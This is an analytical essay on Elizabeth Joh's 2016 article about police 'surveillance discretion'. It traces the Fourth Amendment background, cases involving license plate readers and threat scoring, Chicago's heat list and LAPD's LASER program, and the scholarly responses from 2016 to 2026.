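# Elizabeth Joh's "The New Surveillance Discretion": the argument, its proposals and its reception

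## Choosing whom to watch: the law and the debate before 2016

Police discretion is the freedom of officers and departments to choose whether, when and against whom to act. American legal scholars have written a great deal about choices such as whether to bring a charge. In *The New Surveillance Discretion* (2016), Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, examined an earlier choice, the one police make about whom to pay attention to before any stop, search or arrest. She called the freedom to focus on some people rather than others "surveillance discretion" and argued that computer analysis of large data sets was greatly widening it, in a country with more than 17,000 state and local police departments and very little law on the subject.

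The classic text on police discretion is Joseph Goldstein's *Police Discretion Not to Invoke the Criminal Process*, published in 1960. Goldstein observed that legislatures write criminal laws as if officers will enforce them in every case, but officers do not. They go easy on a narcotics suspect in exchange for information about another offender, or drop a serious assault case unless the victim signs a complaint. Such decisions set the outer limit of law enforcement, since prosecutors, juries, judges and parole boards can only deal with the people the police bring them. The decisions also have, in Goldstein's phrase, extremely low visibility. Unlike an arrest, which leaves a record and may come before a judge, a decision not to arrest often leaves nothing for anyone to review. Goldstein wanted procedures for bringing these decisions into view and evaluating them continually.

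Goldstein was writing about people the police let go, but the point about visibility applies more strongly to people the police only watch. The assault victim at least knows that the police let the attacker go and can complain about it, whereas someone whom officers followed for a week and then dropped as uninteresting will probably never find out.

### What the police needed, and when

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. A search is usually reasonable only if the police first got a warrant from a judge. The definition of a search therefore matters a great deal, because police work that is neither a search nor a seizure needs no justification under the Amendment.

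A detective with only a hunch about a man can sit outside his building, follow him across town, talk to willing neighbors, and read whatever he posts in public. The test courts apply here comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about a bugged telephone. Under that test, the Fourth Amendment protects reasonable expectations of privacy but not what a person "knowingly exposes to the public".

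Next she can turn to his records. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) the Supreme Court held that a caller has no such expectation in the numbers he dials, since he hands them to the phone company voluntarily. Lawyers call the resulting rule the third-party doctrine, and it reaches a long way. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Fourth Amendment Third-Party Doctrine*, counts among the records it opens to the government the websites people visit, the people they email, and their utility, banking and education records. (Congress has put some hurdles back by statute. For phone and internet metadata, for instance, the police must offer specific facts showing that the records matter to an investigation.)

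The detective needs a reason only when she interferes with the man himself. To stop him briefly on the street, she needs reasonable suspicion, a standard from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) that requires facts pointing to this particular man. To arrest him or search him fully, she needs probable cause, a stronger showing, and sometimes a warrant.

The gap at the bottom of this ladder is deliberate. If detectives needed suspicion before they could look at anyone, they would have no way of acquiring it. Joh accepts this, writing that law enforcement would be "unimaginable" without the power to pick out suspects.

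### No right to be free of investigation

Joh collected decisions in which people objected that investigators had picked them for a bad reason, or for none. Courts rejected the objection in the large majority of them. Several federal appeals courts have repeated that there is "no constitutional right to be free of investigation". One of them, the Eighth Circuit, reasoned in *Flowers v. Minneapolis* (2009) that judges who examine investigators' motives tend to chill law enforcement.

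Courts treated undercover work the same way, which involves much more than watching. The best-known example is ABSCAM, an FBI operation of the 1970s that began with stolen property, turned to political corruption and led to the convictions of a US senator and six members of the House. Congress considered requiring a warrant for undercover investigations, but the proposal never became law.

Most of the blunt statements in Joh's footnotes come from lower courts, while the Supreme Court decisions she relies on bear less directly on the choice of target. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Court held that officers' real motive does not make a traffic stop unreasonable, even if they use the violation as an excuse to look for drugs. Joh offers the case as an analogy. The officers in *Whren* had a lawful ground for the stop, and the question of whom to watch never came up. Still, if a hidden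 motive is irrelevant when the police pull somebody over, it is hard to see why it would matter when they only watch.

Standing, the right to bring a case at all, was another obstacle. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the plaintiffs claimed that Army surveillance of civilian political activity infringed their First Amendment rights. The Court held that they lacked standing because they could not show a "specific present objective harm" or the threat of a specific future one. It did not rule that the surveillance was lawful, but its decision means that people who know or fear that the government is watching them usually cannot get a federal court to decide the question. California's courts were more open, and in *White v. Davis* (1975) they allowed a suit over surveillance by the Los Angeles police to go ahead on state-law grounds.

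Joh notes some exceptions. Courts have said that the police may not choose their targets in a discriminatory way, and people can sue over surveillance that interferes with another constitutional right. In October 2015, a few months before her article appeared, a federal appeals court revived such a suit in *Hassan v. City of New York*. The plaintiffs alleged that the New York police had violated the First Amendment and the guarantee of equal protection by running a surveillance program against Newark's Muslim community. The court did not decide whether the police had broken the law.

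That exception may be of little use to an ordinary person. Joh points to the related law on selective prosecution, where a defendant must prove that similar offenders are generally not prosecuted, that the authorities singled him out on purpose, and that they did so on an arbitrary basis. Most such claims fail. A person challenging surveillance would have an even harder time, since he would first have to learn that he had been watched and then learn whom the police had chosen not to watch.

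### Cost and visibility

The law did little to stop the police from watching everyone. Joh says they held back because it would have cost too much and people would have noticed.

The argument from cost is strong because following one person around the clock takes a team of officers, and no ordinary department can spare many such teams. An appeals court reasoned similarly in 1991 that agencies will rarely spend limited manpower "on a mere whim". Technology has made surveillance far cheaper. In her earlier article, *Policing by Numbers* (2014), Joh cites an estimate by Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani that covertly tailing a suspect with five police cars for 28 days costs nearly 775 times as much as tracking him by GPS.

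Visibility is the weaker half of Joh's claim. Her examples are cases of police violence that bystanders filmed and that led to protests, and the point holds for patrol officers on a street. But much traditional surveillance was covert, and an unmarked car outside an apartment building was never very visible to the person inside. The public mostly saw how officers behaved after they had decided to act. The choice of target was already hard to see before anyone automated it, so data tools reduce visibility less than Joh's account implies.

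She supports both limits with *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which the police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and followed its movements for 28 days. All nine justices found a Fourth Amendment search, but the majority relied on the physical trespass of attaching the device, leaving open whether tracking a car without touching it would also be a search. Two concurring opinions looked beyond the trespass. In one, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy had been "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". In the other, Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed "limited police resources and community hostility" as the ordinary checks on abusive policing, and worried that cheap tracking evades them.

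Across the concurrences, five justices supported the idea that long-term tracking might be a search even in public. Scholars call the reasoning the mosaic theory. Anyone can see a single trip, but a month of trips shows where a person worships, which doctors he sees and whom he sleeps with. The Supreme Court returned to the problem in *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018. In 2016 Joh thought the theory might help a defendant whose data the police had singled out for collection. She did not think it would do much to limit software that sifts the records of millions of people at once, because nobody can expect the police to have an individual reason for each record the program reads.

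### The debate over data

Joh first used the term "surveillance discretion" almost in passing in her 2014 article *Policing by Numbers*, which is mostly about three applications of data: software that predicts where crime will happen, citywide surveillance systems, and DNA databanks. In Santa Cruz, California, officers began each shift with a list of 15 squares, each 500 feet on a side, where a program predicted crime. In New York, the police and Microsoft had built a system that combined some 3,000 public cameras, more than 200 license plate readers (cameras that record plates with the time and place) and the department's own databases. Traditional surveillance begins with a suspect, and Joh asked what happens when a person instead "emerges" as a target from a computer's analysis. She suggested that the police's long-standing freedom to investigate might mean something different in such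 cases.

In 2014 Joh still looked largely to the Constitution for a remedy. She wanted courts to rethink the rule that people have no Fourth Amendment protection in public, and to look harder at what the government does with information after acquiring it. By 2016 she had concluded that the Amendment was unlikely to be much use against the power to choose whom to watch, so her article that year turns to local government and auditors.

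Other scholars were writing about the next step after surveillance, the police stop. In a September 2015 review for Jotwell, an online journal where law professors write about recent scholarship they admire, Joh described the problem as two of them saw it. One program predicts from a man's social connections, criminal history and online posts that he is likely to commit a violent crime. Another predicts crime in the place where he is standing. An officer stops him, frisks him and finds an illegal gun. The question is whether the computer's output was enough to make the stop lawful.

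Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, in *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion* (2015), was more receptive than Michael Rich. On Joh's account, Ferguson argued that data could supply far more detailed information than any one officer or informant, and could replace the crude proxies of race, class and neighborhood with something more precise. Rich, in *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment*, then forthcoming, argued that a prediction alone could never be enough, because the Supreme Court requires officers to weigh all the circumstances and he thought software incapable of that. He also worried about bad data. Under *Herring v. United States* (2009), a defendant who wants evidence thrown out because of a database error has to show something like gross or systemic negligence, which is very difficult when the error is inside a program that nobody in the courtroom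 understands.

Joh's view in 2014 lay between the two. She expected courts to accept a prediction as one factor among several, much as they accept an informant's tip. But she feared that an officer sent to a block to look for burglars would start to mistake innocent people for burglars.

The most direct challenge to a pessimistic reading came from Jane Bambauer of the University of Arizona, whose draft, *The Lost Nuance of Big Data Policing* (2015), Joh cited repeatedly. Joh also thanks her for the phrase "decisional freedom", which is in the definition of surveillance discretion. Bambauer published the finished article as *Other People's Papers* (2015). It opens with Quartavious Davis, who robbed a string of businesses around Miami in 2010. The police obtained 67 days of his phone's location records without a warrant, including records for the days when he committed no robberies.

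Bambauer thinks that was wrong, and that the police should need suspicion before they pull one chosen person's history. But they could instead have asked the phone companies which customers had been near three of the robberies within an hour of each. The companies would have returned a few names and almost nothing else about anybody's life, and the officers would not have picked the names. Bambauer calls this a "crime-out" search, as opposed to one that starts from a suspect, and argues that it constrains discretion and weakens confirmation bias. A corrupt officer who invented a crime could use the method to go after an enemy only if he already knew where the enemy had been. A rule demanding individual suspicion for every record would forbid such searches, since most of the people they turn up are innocent.

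Bambauer also asks critics of data to compare it with what officers do without it. Between 2004 and 2009, New York officers gave "high crime area" as a justification for more than 55 percent of their stops. Jeffrey Fagan, an expert witness in the litigation over those stops, compared precincts and found that officers in the safest ones gave it nearly as often, so the crime rate was not what guided them.

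Stephen Henderson's reply, *A Rose By Any Other Name* (2016), called Bambauer's article an important contribution that "provocatively overclaims" its distance from existing reform proposals. A larger difficulty for Joh's purposes is that Bambauer's best example falls outside her definition of surveillance discretion, which covers the search for ongoing and future crime and expressly excludes the use of data to find suspects in completed crimes. Joh's definition does cover mining bulk data for patterns that suggest a crime, but Bambauer is much more guarded about that practice, and would allow the collection only if the police had first designed protocols to keep its use accountable and evenhanded. On this view, filtering can restrain the police, but in the cases Joh cared about, someone has to write the restraints and check that the police follow them.

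Ferguson and Rich had begun their analyses with the stop, and Bambauer had begun with the moment the police obtain a company's records. Neither approach fully covers someone a program flags from public posts or from data the police already hold, and whom officers then only watch. If officers never stop him, they never have to explain to a judge why they chose him. In 2016, Joh asked who should oversee that choice, and with what tools if the Fourth Amendment is not one of them.

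## The 2016 article: wider choice, hidden choices and four questions for oversight

Surveillance discretion, as Joh defines it, ends when the police intervene. In a footnote, she also excludes the use of data on completed crimes, whether to find a suspect or to learn more about one.

Police use the same tools on both sides of that line. If a detective searches a license plate database for cars that were near a murder last Tuesday, her search falls outside the definition, but a search of the same database for cars that keep turning up on a corner where people sell drugs falls within it. On Joh's reading of the Fourth Amendment, the detective needs no particular reason for either search.

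### When software does the looking

In her article, Joh uses "big data" to mean any computer analysis of large sets of digitized data. She uses "automated suspicion" to mean that software, rather than an officer, identifies a person or activity as suspicious. She thinks automated suspicion changes police work in three ways.

Courts have long let officers stop people based on a combination of details that look innocent individually, and a program can combine such details into suspicion across a whole city. It can also do this without a theory. A detective usually starts with a question and looks for data, but when data is collected constantly, a correlation can prompt the question. If a certain pattern of driving or shopping is associated with crime, the police may not care why. Joh illustrates the appeal of this approach with Google's attempt to predict flu outbreaks from 45 search terms,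 then mentions in a footnote that Google closed the site in August 2015 after criticism of its forecasts. The footnote deserves more weight than she gives it, because people who don't know why a pattern holds can't tell when it will stop.

Software can also analyze social ties. Network analysis treats people as points and their phone calls, drug deals or fights as lines between them, then calculates how central each person is. Someone with a short criminal record can rank as highly central because a lot of information passes through him. In Chicago, a shooting victim's name might trigger one warning about four members of a rival gang and another about eight members of the victim's own gang who could retaliate, even though no physical evidence ties any of the twelve to the shooting. The Chicago police also kept a "heat list" of about 400 people whom a computer ranked as likely to commit or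 suffer violence.

Finally, alerts can replace active investigation. An ordinary investigation takes officers' time, so choosing to investigate one person means leaving others alone. Alerts arrive without anyone having to look for suspects, so Joh expects the police to cast suspicion on many more people.

### Oakland's license plates

Her most detailed example is license plate readers. The cameras sit on patrol cars or at fixed spots and can read up to fifty plates a second. The system checks each plate against a "hot list", which may cover stolen cars, unpaid parking tickets or terrorism suspects. One city used its scans to find people behind on their property taxes. Police can also buy access to private databases, which repossession agents help fill by driving around with cameras on their trucks. One company, Vigilant Solutions, reportedly held 2.2 billion scans in 2015.

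Journalists at the news site Ars Technica requested and received three years of license plate records from the police in Oakland, California. The records contained 4.6 million scans of 1.1 million different plates. Most cars appeared only a few times, but one appeared 459 times in two years. With help from a data analyst, the journalists could make educated guesses about drivers' habits and home addresses.

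The hit rate, meaning the share of scans that matched a hot list, was 0.16 percent, so more than 998 of every thousand scans recorded cars that nobody was looking for. Joh offers the figure as a sign that mass collection identifies comparatively few crimes, but it is weak evidence for that. The rate depends on how long the list is, a hit may be a misreading, and an extra scan costs almost nothing. The figure is much better evidence that the database mostly records drivers whom nobody suspected of anything.

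Those drivers matter because the police can search their records for patterns. Joh describes a virtual fence, a boundary on a map that lets the software identify every car that crosses it. Suppose a department draws one around a drug market. The software counts each car's visits and flags any car that came on six or more evenings in a month. An officer looks up the registered owner of a flagged car and starts watching him. Nobody had suspected him before the program ran, and the cameras had recorded him only on a public street.

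Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program flags 500 cars and 25 of them belong to people buying drugs. Narrowing a whole city's traffic to a list on which one name in twenty is right is impressive, but the other 475 people live around the corner, work at the laundromat or often visit their mothers. A threshold of ten evenings would remove some of them from the list, along with some of the buyers. Somebody in the department has to pick that number, and somebody has to decide to put the fence around this corner rather than around an office building whose tenants get their drugs by courier.

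A real proposal came close to this. In February 2016 Joh presented her article at a Harvard symposium, which Choi (2016) summarized in *HLPR 2016 Symposium Day 1*. One of her examples was a Los Angeles City Council proposal to scan license plates in neighborhoods known for prostitution and mail "Dear John" letters to the owners' homes. The letter would go to the car's registered owner even if someone else had been driving or he had been there for an unrelated reason.

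Oakland's 290 fixed cameras made 638.7 million reads in 2025, about 400 times the old yearly volume, according to a police report in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026). The system produced 1.1 million alerts, or 1.7 per thousand reads. This figure is not strictly comparable with the older one because it includes alerts from other departments' lists. The police have switched off alerts for stolen cars and stolen plates because they do not have the officers to respond. Joh was right that watching would become easy, but responding still takes officers, so the department must still choose which alerts to pursue.

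### Beware in Fresno and Bellingham

Joh's example of social media analysis is Beware, which Intrado sold to police as a way to learn what they might face at a 911 call. It searched billions of commercial and public records, including arrest histories, online comments and recent purchases, and gave people a "threat rating". The police in Fresno, California, were among its first users. ABA Journal's *This high-tech police department trawls social media, license plates* explains that the software took the address of a call, identified the residents and rated each one. The Cullman Times' *The new way police are surveilling you* (2016), a syndicated Washington Post story, opens with an operator looking up a man who had reportedly threatened his ex-girlfriend. The software rated him red, the highest of its three color ratings.

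A Fresno council member who asked for his own rating was rated no threat, but his home was rated yellow. After a public backlash, the police stopped using the colors, KVPR's *Fresno PD Drops Color-Coded Threat Assessments* reported in January 2016. About two months later, the council voted 5–0 against a five-year, $132,000 contract for the software, according to Government Technology's *Fresno Council Halts Purchase of Data Software Wanted by Police*.

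Beware does not fit Joh's definition well. The caller picks the address, and the police would go there anyway. The score mostly affects how dangerous they expect the visit to be. That matters a great deal to the person who opens the door, but it is not a choice about whom to watch. The definition fits better for everyone else in the house, because the software rates people the caller never mentioned.

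Joh is more interested in how a city finds out about such a product. In June 2014 the police in Bellingham, Washington, planned to ask the federal Department of Justice for $25,000 to buy Beware. The item looked routine, but Northwest Citizen's *DOJ Grant Brings Confusion and Anger to City Council Meeting* describes six or seven residents attacking it at the first hearing. More than a dozen spoke at a second hearing two weeks later. By then, according to Northwest Citizen's *Intrado Not to Intrude in Bellingham* (2014), the council had learned that the grant would pay for only the first of five years and the city would owe another $80,000 for the rest. Intrado kept its scoring method secret, and the police could offer only anecdotes, not studies, to show that the product was useful. The council voted to ask the police chief and the mayor to withdraw the request, and they agreed.

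Joh tells this story to show that without a disclosure rule, elected officials may learn of new surveillance tools only "by accident or happenstance". The details fit that lesson loosely, since the police themselves had put the purchase on the council's agenda, though just for information and without sending anyone to answer questions. The council's bigger problem, which Joh mentions in a footnote, was that it had no authority to block the grant; it won because the administration chose to go along.

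### Gains on the street, choices in the software

Joh criticizes the old way of choosing suspects. Nothing is suspicious in itself, she writes, so officers rely on shortcuts that often involve race and class. Software might reduce that bias. It might also turn police attention toward crimes such as insider trading, where a program can search securities data for odd patterns and the police would otherwise need an inside informant. Informants can name only people they know, from neighborhoods they know, so relying on them less could make the pool of suspects less skewed.

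She also expects better records. An outsider can examine a program's inputs and outputs, provided that somebody keeps them and grants access, whereas nobody can inspect what an officer was thinking when he noticed a man on a corner. The officer may not know himself, and courts have shown little interest in finding out.

Thomas Abt of the Harvard Kennedy School, one of two commentators at the symposium, said that most of the powers Joh described were still theoretical or anecdotal, and that good data could spare innocent people the stops that crude tactics impose on them. The other, Vivek Krishnamurthy of Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, argued that data tools often reduce discretion because officers have to justify their actions with data, and that the tools move decisions up the chain of command, where they get more scrutiny. According to Choi, Joh agreed that the tools can reduce discretion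 at ground level, but replied that other choices remain in the input data and the program's design, where they are harder to see.

Predictive policing software involves what Joh calls hidden discretion. Someone chooses the mathematical model, the data it uses and how the results appear on a screen. Departments then choose where to use the tool. Joh notes that the software concentrated on property crime because its predictions of other crimes were less accurate, so a technical limit shaped police priorities.

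The data also reflects choices officers made earlier. Officers fill in contact cards about people who talk to them voluntarily on the street. If a department judges its officers partly by how many cards they produce, they'll tend to go where cards are easy to get. Once the cards are in a database, they look like neutral facts about a neighborhood. Arrest records for minor offenses also depend on officers' choices, because officers let so many people off. A program that uses these records can send more officers to the same streets, where they will make more arrests and fill in more cards.

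The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, mapped eight days of Oakland's license plate scans from when the city's cameras were mounted on patrol cars. It found that the cameras disproportionately scanned poorer neighborhoods, and that the scans did not follow reported crime, or even reported car crime. The group compared the maps by eye, and part of the pattern came from officers driving to and from headquarters, but a database can be skewed without anyone intending it.

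Joh also worries about errors, and her main example is Denise Green, a 47-year-old Black woman with no criminal record. (Joh spells the name Greene.) Judge William Sessions (2014) set out what happened in *Denise Green v. City and County of San Francisco*. One night in March 2009, a plate reader on a San Francisco patrol car misread the 3 in her plate as a 7. The photo was too blurry to check. The officers had a suspect in their car, so they radioed the number in, and the dispatcher replied that the plate was wanted and belonged to a gray GMC truck. Green was driving a burgundy Lexus. A sergeant who knew about the mismatch saw that the first three characters agreed and stopped behind her at a red light, but he did not read the rest. At least four officers then drew their guns. The sergeant handcuffed Green on her knees, and the police searched her and her car before he ran the whole plate.

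San Francisco did not dispute that police need more than an unconfirmed hit to justify a stop, and the appeals court held that a jury could find the police had violated Green's rights. The plate reader got one character wrong, and the sergeant had several chances to catch the mistake by reading the plate. Green could bring a Fourth Amendment claim only because the police stopped her. If the sergeant had just followed her because of the same mistake, she most likely would have had no such claim.

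Even so, Joh argues, surveillance itself does harm, which she calls a surveillance tax. People who know that the police may be watching speak and move less freely. A visit from an officer can also make the neighbors think that someone has become an informant, which in some places could get him killed. These harms arise only when people know or suspect that surveillance is happening. For someone watched in complete secrecy, the danger lies more in what the police do next.

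Joh also worries about losing good discretion. Officers give people breaks, and an officer who knows a neighborhood can tell that the car outside the drug house every Sunday belongs to a churchgoer next door. A program lacks this information unless someone has recorded it. How much good discretion is lost depends on whether officers are free to ignore an alert, which Joh doesn't discuss.

All of this is harder to examine because the sellers want secrecy. The Harris Corporation, the main maker of devices that imitate a cell tower to collect data from nearby phones, required police to sign nondisclosure agreements. In a Baltimore case, prosecutors withdrew evidence rather than discuss whether the police had used such a device. Vigilant's terms barred police customers from volunteering any information about its products to the media without written consent. Even without such an agreement, a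 company can treat its methods as trade secrets and is not subject to public records laws. Police departments also differ in what they disclose. Oakland released its plate scans, while the Los Angeles police and sheriff's departments fought a request for theirs in court.

### Four questions

Joh's proposals take the form of four questions for local governments to ask.

Joh's first question is whether the tool exists. She wants police to get approval before they buy surveillance technology, and points to a Seattle ordinance that required the city council's consent. Her second question is how the tool is being used. She suggests a written use policy, logs of what the police do with the tool, and independent auditors who can see both the technology and its data. That access also makes it possible to ask her third question, how accurate the tool is. By this she mostly means examining the raw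 information, such as arrests or the contestable label of "gang member". Her last question is how effective the tool is, and whether the results are worth the financial, institutional and social costs.

Joh's question about accuracy is harder to answer than she suggests. An auditor can check a misread plate against the car. But if a program flags a man as likely to shoot someone, an officer visits him, and he shoots nobody, the program may have been wrong or the visit may have worked.

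Effectiveness is similarly hard to judge. Oakland's police credited their plate readers with 162 arrests in 2025. The department puts the price of the service at $900,000 to $1.2 million a year, which works out to about $5,500 to $7,500 an arrest, not counting any recovered cars and guns. Nobody knows how many of those arrests officers would have made without the readers.

More basically, approving a purchase does not settle whom an officer may look up. Even after a council has held hearings, read the contract and voted yes, a detective can search for any plate she likes. If surveillance discretion is the freedom to choose a target, then purchase approval controls how powerful the tools are but not whom officers target. A council that rejects a purchase, as Fresno's did, removes one way of exercising that discretion.

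A use policy can do more. Under the Oakland Police Department's *Departmental General Order I-12* (2024), officers could search stored plate scans only for listed purposes, such as finding missing people or investigating burglaries and violent crime, or in response to a court order. They needed "Reasonable Suspicion or greater", and the system had to record who searched, for what and why. The suspicion requirement applies the constitutional standard for stopping a person on the street to looking up where a car has been.

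The rule is less clear about what the officer must suspect. The department says its searches begin with a past crime, and that officers search by camera location when they have no plate number. The suspicion in such a search concerns the crime, because there is no suspect yet. Joh's footnote excludes these investigations. For a search that worried her, such as a virtual fence around a drug market, "reasonable suspicion" could mean suspicion that people sell drugs there, a standard nearly any fence would meet, or suspicion of each driver, which no fence could meet.

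Checking compliance is harder still. For its report on 2025, the department sampled 500 searches and dropped four that the software had generated automatically. Of the remaining 496, 98 percent included a case or incident number and all named a type of crime. But the software makes officers pick an offense from a menu before they can search, so a perfect result on that item is almost guaranteed. The audit showed that officers had entered a reason, but did not test whether the reason was true or amounted to reasonable suspicion. The department also conducted the audit itself, although Joh had asked for independent auditors.

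The policy also covers only some of the searches. Other departments can use Oakland's data if they agree to document a lawful purpose, and their custom lists produced 330,905 of the 1.1 million alerts in 2025. Oakland's police do not always learn who was on those lists or what came of the alerts. In 2026 the department put a revised policy before the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission. It keeps the reasonable suspicion standard and bars use of the data for immigration enforcement, but adds illegal dumping and reckless driving to the permitted reasons for a search. The 2024 order allowed searches "solely" for the purposes it listed, but the revised policy replaces "solely" with "including".

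## Scholars answer and test the argument, 2016 to 2026

Thomas Abt and Vivek Krishnamurthy, the two commentators at the 2016 Harvard symposium, each made a claim that later evidence can test. Abt said the Chicago police used their computer-ranked heat list to offer people help as well as to scare them. Krishnamurthy expected decisions to get more scrutiny as the use of data moved them up the chain of command.

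Joh told Abt that good uses would not be enough, because the public should know what the police collect and how they might use it against people. She also conceded more than she does in her article. In Choi's paraphrase, she said that the surveillance question was "over in a sense", and that the real question was who controls the data and who can access it.

### Chicago's heat list

Abt described the official purpose accurately. The Chicago Police Department says that on a home visit, officers warn a person about the risks he is running and offer to connect him with social services. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the 2013 pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research organization, and reported what happened in *Predictions put into practice*.

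The first version of the model estimated each person's risk of being murdered, not whether he would kill anyone. If the police arrested two men together and somebody later murdered one of them, the survivor's score went up, and so did the score of anyone the police had arrested with the survivor. The model counted such links over five years and gave recent ones more weight.

A police operations center then edited the results. Each of the 22 districts was supposed to get its 20 highest scorers plus everyone with the maximum score, but the center added and dropped people based on its own intelligence. The 426 people on the final list were therefore not the 426 with the highest scores. District commanders received the names with almost no instructions. Seven districts sent officers to find the people on the list, usually at home, ten told officers to talk to any they noticed, and five did some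 of both. The commander or a deputy in just one district brought along someone from a nonprofit that arranged services. That was the only formal offer of help the researchers found, and it covered less than 5 percent of the list.

The department refused to assign people to the list at random, so the researchers built a comparison group from 17,754 people who had links to homicide victims but were not on the list, giving the most weight to those whose scores and records resembled the 426. Over the next year, people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than the comparison group. Three of them were murdered, out of 405 homicide victims in the city. Their murder rate was 233 times that of residents without a criminal record, but 423 of the 426 survived the year. Homicides fell by about four a month when the list was introduced, but the researchers found drops at least as large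 when they repeated the analysis with false start dates in each of the six months before.

Officers were 50 percent more likely to fill in at least one contact card about people on the list. People on the list were also 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although this estimate is based on only nine people arrested from the list and five from the matched group. The police explained that when somebody was shot, they looked for suspects on the list, which was a ranking of likely victims.

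Joh's definition of surveillance discretion excludes that use, since the shooting had already happened, but it covers the decision to put a man on the list and watch him. In practice the two uses are hard to separate, because once his name is on the list, officers can use it for either purpose.

The department kept changing the model, so the pilot is not a fair test of everything Abt had in mind. The developers reported that 29 percent of the 400 people ranked highest by a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months, a much better result than the pilot's. But neither the department nor RAND evaluated versions two through five, and the police were already using version five when RAND published its evaluation of version one.

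The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that 399,412 people had a risk score by July 2018, because the department scored everyone it had arrested within a four-year period, whatever the offense. People who had been shot but never arrested did not get a score, although the program was meant partly to protect victims. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. Any sworn officer could look them up, and some badly misread them. About 16 percent of the people with a score were confirmed gang members, but one commander guessed 95 percent and another officer thought all of them were.

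The same score could lead to help or to punishment. It could prompt a home visit, but district commanders could also use it as one of ten criteria for a program that aimed to convict and imprison repeat offenders. Even the visit carried a threat, because a person who had received one could face harsher charges if the police arrested him again. Joh (2025), in *Police Technology Experiments*, cites a magazine's finding that 26 people with scores attended a meeting about social services in 2016, while the police arrested 280. The attendance figure doesn't show how many people the police invited, and officers might have made many of those arrests without any score.

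On this evidence, Chicago offered some help, but not much. Abt's other objection, that such tools were mostly theoretical, has held up less well. Chicago gave 399,412 people scores. The police were not watching them all, but any officer could look up any of them, which is close to the widening of choice that Joh predicted.

The department shut the program down on November 1, 2019, after $3.8 million in federal grants. It had never obtained the model from the university that built it. The home visits continued without the software, and officers kept the discretion to choose whom to visit by other means.

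### Inside the Los Angeles police

In *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), the sociologist Sarah Brayne reported on two and a half years of fieldwork with the Los Angeles police. She interviewed and observed 75 people, 31 of them more than once, rode in patrol cars and a helicopter, and sat with analysts as they worked. She also visited a regional intelligence center and interviewed employees of the companies that sold the software. Because divisions adopted the tools at different times, she could observe some divisions both before and after adoption.

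Brayne found five changes, some much bigger than others. Scoring people and forecasting crime mostly quantified what police already did, while automatic alerts changed more. In her view, the most fundamental changes were that police databases now included people who had never had any contact with the police, and that officers could search those databases together with data from other institutions.

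Her best-known example is the point system in Operation LASER, a program that began in 2011. A person got five points each for a violent criminal history, gang affiliation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. Every police contact added one point, so five conversations with officers counted as much as a handgun arrest. A high score gave officers a reason to stop someone, and each stop raised the score. One officer described stopping a man for jaywalking one day and for not using his turn signal the next, which added two points.

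An officer told Brayne that undercover units watched some of the higher scorers "on a daily basis". This almost exactly matches Joh's definition of surveillance discretion. Officers also said that the department had adopted the points partly to show that it was not targeting people by race. Krishnamurthy was right that data would make the police justify their choices, although part of the justification was a count of the officers' own earlier choices.

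The alerts support Joh's account more strongly. Officers using Palantir's software could request an alert whenever a particular person, car or address appeared in a new record. The software also linked a person with a high score to siblings, lovers, co-workers and cars, and officers could get alerts about those people too. A detective told Brayne that he could see how often other officers had searched for a name, and that he took many searches as a bad sign even if the person had not been arrested.

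Other uses were closer to the searches Jane Bambauer had defended, which start from a crime and work toward a suspect. After thieves stole copper wire from three places, the police searched for cars that plate readers had recorded near all three and found the one involved. In another case, someone dumped a body near a tourist attraction, and a plate reader recorded three cars around that time, one each from Utah, New Mexico and Compton, a city in Los Angeles County. A sergeant told Brayne that the police chose among the three by assuming the Compton car was the likeliest. Its owner turned out to belong to a gang at war with the victim's, and the police arrested him.

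Patrol officers did not always follow the software's suggestions, and many said they already knew where the crime was. Brayne and Christin (2020), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, compared the Los Angeles fieldwork with a study of a criminal court and found that people in both places were slow to cooperate or obscured the data. They feared that the tools would devalue their experience and let managers watch them. A later study, *Algorithmic crime prevention. From abstract police to precision policing*, likewise found that much depends on how officers use a prediction.

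In *Nightmarish Implements*, a 2021 review of Brayne's book *Predict and Surveil*, the law professor Stephen Galoob writes that the city's police formally ended LASER in 2019 but continued with similar strategies. He was more worried about what happens when watching leads to a stop. An officer may have facts about a man that fall short of reasonable suspicion. If a program rates the man suspicious based on the same facts, the officer has learned nothing new, but Galoob thinks a court would probably accept the rating. His argument works when the program uses only the officer's facts. A program that also uses data on where the man's car was the night before adds evidence, and a judge may find it hard to tell the two situations apart.

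### More discretion, or discretion somewhere else

Brayne cites Joh's 2016 article twice. She uses it to support her claim that data-based surveillance is less visible than street policing. She also cites it, alongside Justice Sotomayor's opinion in *Jones*, when arguing that police can lawfully combine several tools to learn things that would once have required a warrant.

Brayne herself reached a different conclusion, writing with Christin that predictive tools "do not replace, but rather displace discretion" to less visible and less accountable parts of an organization. In *Predictive Policing*, a presentation to New Mexico legislators, Brayne (2023) said that discretion moves to "earlier, less visible" phases of police work. The two claims differ slightly, because discretion can be less visible without coming earlier, as when a detective searches a database after a murder.

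Joh's claim is about how much discretion the police have, while Brayne's is about who exercises it and when, so either can be true without the other. When an officer follows a map to patrol one block instead of another, the map's designer makes a choice the officer used to make, and the police as a whole may have no more discretion than before. When plate readers record every car that passes, the department gets a choice that nobody had before. LASER had both effects, because the people who set the points influenced whom patrol officers noticed, and officers could now recognize people they had never met.

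Brayne's account is compatible with Joh's because Brayne does not claim that the total amount of discretion stays fixed as it moves from one place to another. She describes surveillance that reaches more people and follows each of them further, which fits Joh's account well. Neither scholar measured the total amount of discretion. Brayne chose Los Angeles because its police department was ahead of others, and fieldwork of this kind can show that choices moved but not how many there are.

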